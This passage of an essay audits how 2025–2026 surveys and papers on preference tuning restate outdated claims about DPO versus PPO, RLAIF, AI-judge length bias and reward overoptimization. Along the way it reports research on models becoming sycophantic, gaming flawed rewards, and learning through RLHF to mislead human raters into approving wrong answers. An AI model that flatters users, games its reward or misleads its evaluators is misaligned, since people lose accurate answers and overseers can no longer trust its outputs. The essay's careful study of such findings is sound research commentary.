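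Sycophancy may also have causes other than user ratings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on pairs judged by GPT produced less sycophancy than training on pairs that always favored the larger Qwen model's response, with no person or AI judging them.

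## How surveys repeated the claims

Someone choosing a training method is more likely to start with a survey, a textbook or the background section of a recent paper than to read dozens of original papers, and so may inherit outdated claims. In the examples below, authors sometimes missed newer evidence, but more often they repeated a finding without the conditions under which it held.

### Eight texts from 2025 and 2026

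Three of the examples are surveys. Liu, Shi and Sun review RLHF for statisticians. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) covers a wider range of methods, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) collects ways models exploit flawed rewards. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) are tutorials, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) is a textbook.

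The other two are research papers that mention the claims only as background. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) proposes an alternative to DPO. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures how much extra text chatbots write when a short answer would do.

The table lists selected texts that either repeat or correct a claim, so it can't show how common either is. The last column gives evidence that was already public when each text appeared.

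| Text | Claim | Source cited | Other evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Aggarwal, July 2025 | DPO "can match or exceed" PPO on sentiment control and summarization | The DPO paper, 2023 | Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues, both 2024, found PPO ahead on other tasks |
| Patel, September 2025 | RLAIF performs comparably to RLHF | Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Sharma and colleagues, 2024, which Patel also cites |
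| Najafi and Fyshe, October 2025 | PPO does worse than DPO | The DPO paper, 2023 | The same two 2024 comparisons |
| Borisov and colleagues, January 2026 | GPT-4 favors longer answers when it acts as a judge | Two papers, 2023 and 2024 | GPT-4 had rejected most of the padded lists in 2023 |
| Liu, Shi and Sun, April 2026 | RLAIF can match RLHF on tasks such as summarization and dialogue | Lee and colleagues, 2024 | *RLTHF*, 2025, found AI labels behind on dialogue |
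| Wang and colleagues, April 2026 | Overoptimization is "a structural guarantee" | Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Several experiments since 2023 showed little or no decline |
| Bista, August 2026 | Well-tuned online PPO can beat DPO | Xu and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly agrees |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | DPO and RLHF "are not equivalent" | Win rates matching those of Xu and colleagues, 2024 | Agrees, for actual training runs |

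### The claims in context

The clearest outdated claim is in an appendix by Najafi and Fyshe. They write that "empirical evaluations" suggest PPO does worse than DPO, but the only evaluation they cite is the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. Xu and colleagues had published the opposite result 18 months earlier. Their paper wasn't obscure, since a January 2026 survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, lists both it and Ivison and colleagues' comparison in its references. Najafi and Fyshe's experiments don't include PPO, so the claim doesn't affect their results, which may be why nobody caught it.

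They did test another popular claim, that SimPO beats DPO, and report that they could not reproduce it. On a model with 360 million parameters, DPO's best win rate was 71.8% and SimPO's was about 41%. But the test was probably unfair to SimPO. The version of SimPO's loss printed in their paper doesn't divide by the length of the answer, and most of SimPO's gain seemed to depend on that step. Even if their code did include it, they only tried values of beta from 0.01 to 0.5, while SimPO's inventors recommend at least 2.0.

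Najafi and Fyshe also write in their background section that DPO outperformed SimPO in all of their experiments, but with their smallest model, SimPO peaked at about 37% and DPO at 16.3%.

Srivastava and Aggarwal's claim about DPO is easier to defend because they name sentiment control and summarization, the tasks on which the 2023 paper did report that result. But their introduction omits later comparisons on dialogue and code that favored PPO, which a reader choosing a method for a coding model would need to know about. The claim was still in the June 2026 version.

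Four of the texts report the evidence on AI feedback with varying care. In their introduction, Srivastava and Aggarwal say only that RLAIF cuts costs "while maintaining comparable performance", without naming any tasks or models. Liu and colleagues name the tasks, write that RLAIF "can match" RLHF, and add that a biased or overconfident AI judge can distort training. Bista calls RLAIF "competitive in some settings". Patel gives the most detail, reporting Lee and colleagues' results task by task and then describing Sharma and colleagues' critique.

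The careful versions are not outdated. No later study has shown that human labels are better in general, and "can match" is a fair description of a tie on a few tasks. But Liu and colleagues overlooked a finding in *RLTHF*, which they cite for the point that many systems keep some human supervision. *RLTHF* also found that AI labels alone did worse than human labels on dialogue, one of the two tasks Liu and colleagues had just named.

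Borisov and colleagues support a claim about AI judges with papers from 2023 and 2024. Those papers are still good evidence about GPT-4, which is the judge named in that sentence of the related-work section. The main tests of newer judges on text date from 2026, so a paper from January could hardly have relied on them. Borisov and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Hu and colleagues, which found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, a qualification that many writers leave out.

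Their own results don't depend on the claim. They gave 76 models 304 prompts that called for very short answers, such as the name of a capital city, and counted, without using an AI judge, how many characters each response had beyond a minimal correct one.

### From a curve to a guarantee

Wang and colleagues cite recent work, including the 2025 study of repeated RLHF rounds and a 2026 study of reward models that reason, but they describe overoptimization less accurately than the 2022 paper they start from. They write that too much training against a flawed reward will eventually lower quality, that this "proves" Goodhart's law (a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it), and that the decline is "a structural guarantee".

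A simulation with one gold reward model can't prove a law of that kind, and Gao and colleagues had already described an exception: the decline doesn't happen when the noise is independent and bell-shaped. Later experiments found practical exceptions, such as Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs with cautious ensembles. A decline could still occur in those experiments under heavier optimization, but it isn't guaranteed.

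Wang and colleagues base the word "guarantee" on their Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A reward compresses many human goals into a single number, so good and bad answers can receive the same score. According to the hypothesis, strong optimization then finds the bad answers, and the model and its evaluator may adapt to each other in ways that preserve the blind spots. This plausibly explains many failures, but compression alone doesn't imply a decline in quality. If a sound proof and a fake one earn the same score, training favors the fake only if it is easier to produce. That depends on the task and the model, so it has to be measured.

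Bista covers the same finding more accurately in less space. The textbook shows the learned reward rising while true preference levels off or falls, and the caption calls the curves schematic. That description is accurate because the evidence supports the general shape much better than any particular formula.

### Texts that did update

Bista also corrects the claim about DPO. The textbook calls DPO simpler and often strong, but says carefully tuned PPO with fresh answers can outperform it on harder problems. It cites two papers from 2024 for this. Xu and colleagues compare the two methods directly, while Tajwar and colleagues mainly support the point about fresh answers. The textbook was published in August 2026 but still introduces these results as "recent empirical work".

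The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues reports the same win rates as Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, with PPO ahead of DPO. Stefano Ermon co-wrote both the tutorial and the original 2023 DPO paper, so this correction comes in part from one of DPO's inventors.

Liu and colleagues make a similar qualification on theoretical grounds. DPO assumes a single scale of quality and the Bradley–Terry formula, they explain, and how it compares with RLHF depends on how much data is available and what the models can represent. A separate reward model helps most when data is scarce or the assumptions are wrong. They don't cite the main head-to-head training runs, so readers don't learn how much the methods differ.

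*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, introduces DPO briefly and accurately as "Simpler but less flexible than online RL". This description is about as short as "DPO matches PPO", and nothing published since 2023 contradicts it.

### A finding turned around

The audit of the code behind *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gave later authors a reason to cite that paper more carefully. Liu and colleagues cite it without mentioning the audit, though their revision is recent enough to include papers from ICML 2026. A more basic problem is that they cite it, along with a 2022 paper, for outputs that score well with the reward model but are "judged poorly by humans".

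Wen and colleagues reported nearly the reverse. After training, people approved of the models' answers more often. If people judged the exploitative answers poorly, a developer could catch the problem by asking raters. But the raters in this experiment were fooled, so a developer would need known right answers or better-informed judges.

One citation can't show how researchers in general have treated the paper since the audit. Knowing about the audit would not have been enough to correct this one, because the sentence was also wrong about the original result. An accurate citation would need to include that people accepted more wrong answers after training, and that in the question-answering tests the reward model never saw the text on which the questions were based.

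Survey authors can easily miss an independent audit of a paper because it isn't attached to the paper, as a journal's retraction notice or correction can be. Someone who finds the paper through a conference website or another survey's reference list may never learn that the audit exists.

### How a claim outlives its evidence

Delay is the most innocent reason a survey repeats an outdated claim. Writing a survey takes months, and peer review can take longer. In 2007, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues measured how long 100 systematic reviews in medicine lasted before new evidence was important enough to warrant an update. The median was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews needed an update within two years of publication, and 7% already needed one on the day they were published.

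Those figures don't transfer directly to AI, because AI experiments take days or weeks, while clinical trials often take years. Reviews of preference tuning probably go out of date faster. Xu and colleagues' comparison appeared less than a year after the DPO paper, so a survey begun in mid-2023 could have been outdated before it was finished. But when a paper cites other work from 2025, delay can't explain a gap of 18 months.

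The standard practice of citing papers by their conference year also makes old results look newer. Liu and colleagues date the overoptimization curves to 2023, the first ensemble experiments to 2024 and Wen and colleagues' study to 2025, but all three papers had appeared online a year earlier. Readers who judge a result's age by its citation will therefore often be a year off. Judges and base models change every few months, so the models tested can be a whole generation older than the citation suggests.

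A second cause is the habit of citing the first paper on a topic. This properly credits an invention, but it misleads when the same citation also serves as evidence that the invention works better than its rivals, because inventors usually publish the most favorable comparison, and later ones often follow. For instance, Patel reports that the method SPPO significantly outperformed DPO and IPO, based on SPPO's own paper. This may be true, since the larger sweeps didn't test SPPO, but by then they had shown that most such leads shrink when researchers tune every method equally.

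Research on failed replications suggests that contrary evidence does little to change what people cite. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied papers from three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. Only 12% of the citations that appeared after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

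The parallel is imperfect because most people who cite the DPO paper are naming a method they used, and the method works whether or not it beats PPO. The 12% figure is more relevant to claims like Wen and colleagues', where people cite the paper for its finding. But that figure comes from the social sciences, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for preference tuning.

A claim can also lose its conditions within a single paper. In their related-work section, Borisov and colleagues write that GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers. Their abstract says more generally that evaluations judged by language models can induce length bias, without naming a model or a year. Both sentences are reasonable in context, but citing only the abstract can lead readers to apply a finding about GPT-4 to every AI judge. Najafi and Fyshe similarly cite a 2024 paper for judges' "known tendency" to prefer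 longer outputs, although one of their own judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a newer model. The assumption did no harm there, since it only led them to use length-controlled win rates.

Copying from earlier surveys is harder to establish. The best evidence would be the same unusual mistake in several texts, and these eight don't contain one. But Patel makes two mistakes that others could repeat if they relied on his summary without reading the original papers. Patel writes that *HRLAIF* recommends a hybrid of AI and human feedback. The name suggests this, but the method's labels come from an AI in several steps. Patel also credits a 2022 paper by Glaese and colleagues with deriving written principles from preference data. As Bista correctly says, that paper is about Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human judgments about specific rules.

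### arXiv's rule and surveys written by AI

Most papers on preference tuning first appear on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before or alongside formal publication. On October 31, 2025, its computer science section announced that it would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Its moderators explained that generative AI had made such articles easy to produce. The section was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, most of them little more than annotated bibliographies.

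The rule should reduce the number of careless surveys from which authors can copy mistakes, but it will do less about outdated claims. Peer review adds months between writing and publication, so a survey will be more out of date when it appears unless its authors update it. Reviewers are also more likely to notice that a survey has no argument than that one sentence among several hundred citations is out of date. The rule also doesn't apply to research papers, where Najafi and Fyshe's claim about PPO appeared.

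Researchers disagree about whether AI should write surveys. In a 2025 position paper, Jianghao Lin and colleagues compared the flood of AI-generated surveys to a denial-of-service attack on the research community, because a survey now takes far less effort to generate than to check. AutoSurvey, a 2024 system that drafts surveys automatically, was built because new papers appear faster than people can review them.

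An automated survey could be rerun every month, which would nearly eliminate delay but would not necessarily fix the other reasons surveys repeat outdated claims. A system that works mainly from abstracts will repeat claims as the original papers stated them, and if it weighs papers by citations, it will favor the first paper over the correction. A useful test is to give such a system the DPO literature and check whether it reports the tasks, model sizes and tuning behind each comparison, which surveys written by people should also report.

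### Living reviews and dated claims

Medical researchers have tried to keep evidence current through living reviews, which they commit to updating as new studies appear. Preference tuning seems well suited to this because its papers and surveys are already online and easy to revise. But a new version doesn't mean that anyone has rechecked the old claims. Srivastava and Aggarwal's survey was revised at least once in the year after its first version, and its introduction still gave only the favorable comparison for DPO. A living review needs someone to recheck its existing conclusions, which is tedious and brings little academic credit.

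Findings are much easier to update when a script can rerun the measurements. Borisov and colleagues maintain a live leaderboard of how wordy chatbots are, so their measurements can stay current even as their related-work section goes out of date. A similar leaderboard could track length bias in AI judges. The 2023 test used only 23 padded lists and needs no human raters, so running it on every major new judge would cost very little. It would also give results from the same test on old and new models, which are now missing. Human comparisons of RLHF and RLAIF are too expensive to repeat that often.

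Surveys could also give a date and conditions for each claim, which takes even less work and helps even if no one updates the text later. Instead of "DPO matches PPO", a survey could say that in a 2023 experiment with a 6-billion-parameter model, DPO's summaries did slightly better than PPO's with GPT-4 as the judge, and that better-tuned PPO led in several comparisons from 2024. Instead of "RLAIF performs comparably to RLHF", it could say that raters in a 2023 experiment found no significant difference on summaries and helpful dialogue. The date should be that of the experiment, not of the conference. These sentences are longer, but a reader in 2028 could tell how old the evidence is and whether it covers their case.

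The next author can drop a date as easily as any other condition. A date also doesn't help when the result is described wrongly, as it was with Wen and colleagues' study. The only remedy is to read the paper and check what its human evaluators did.
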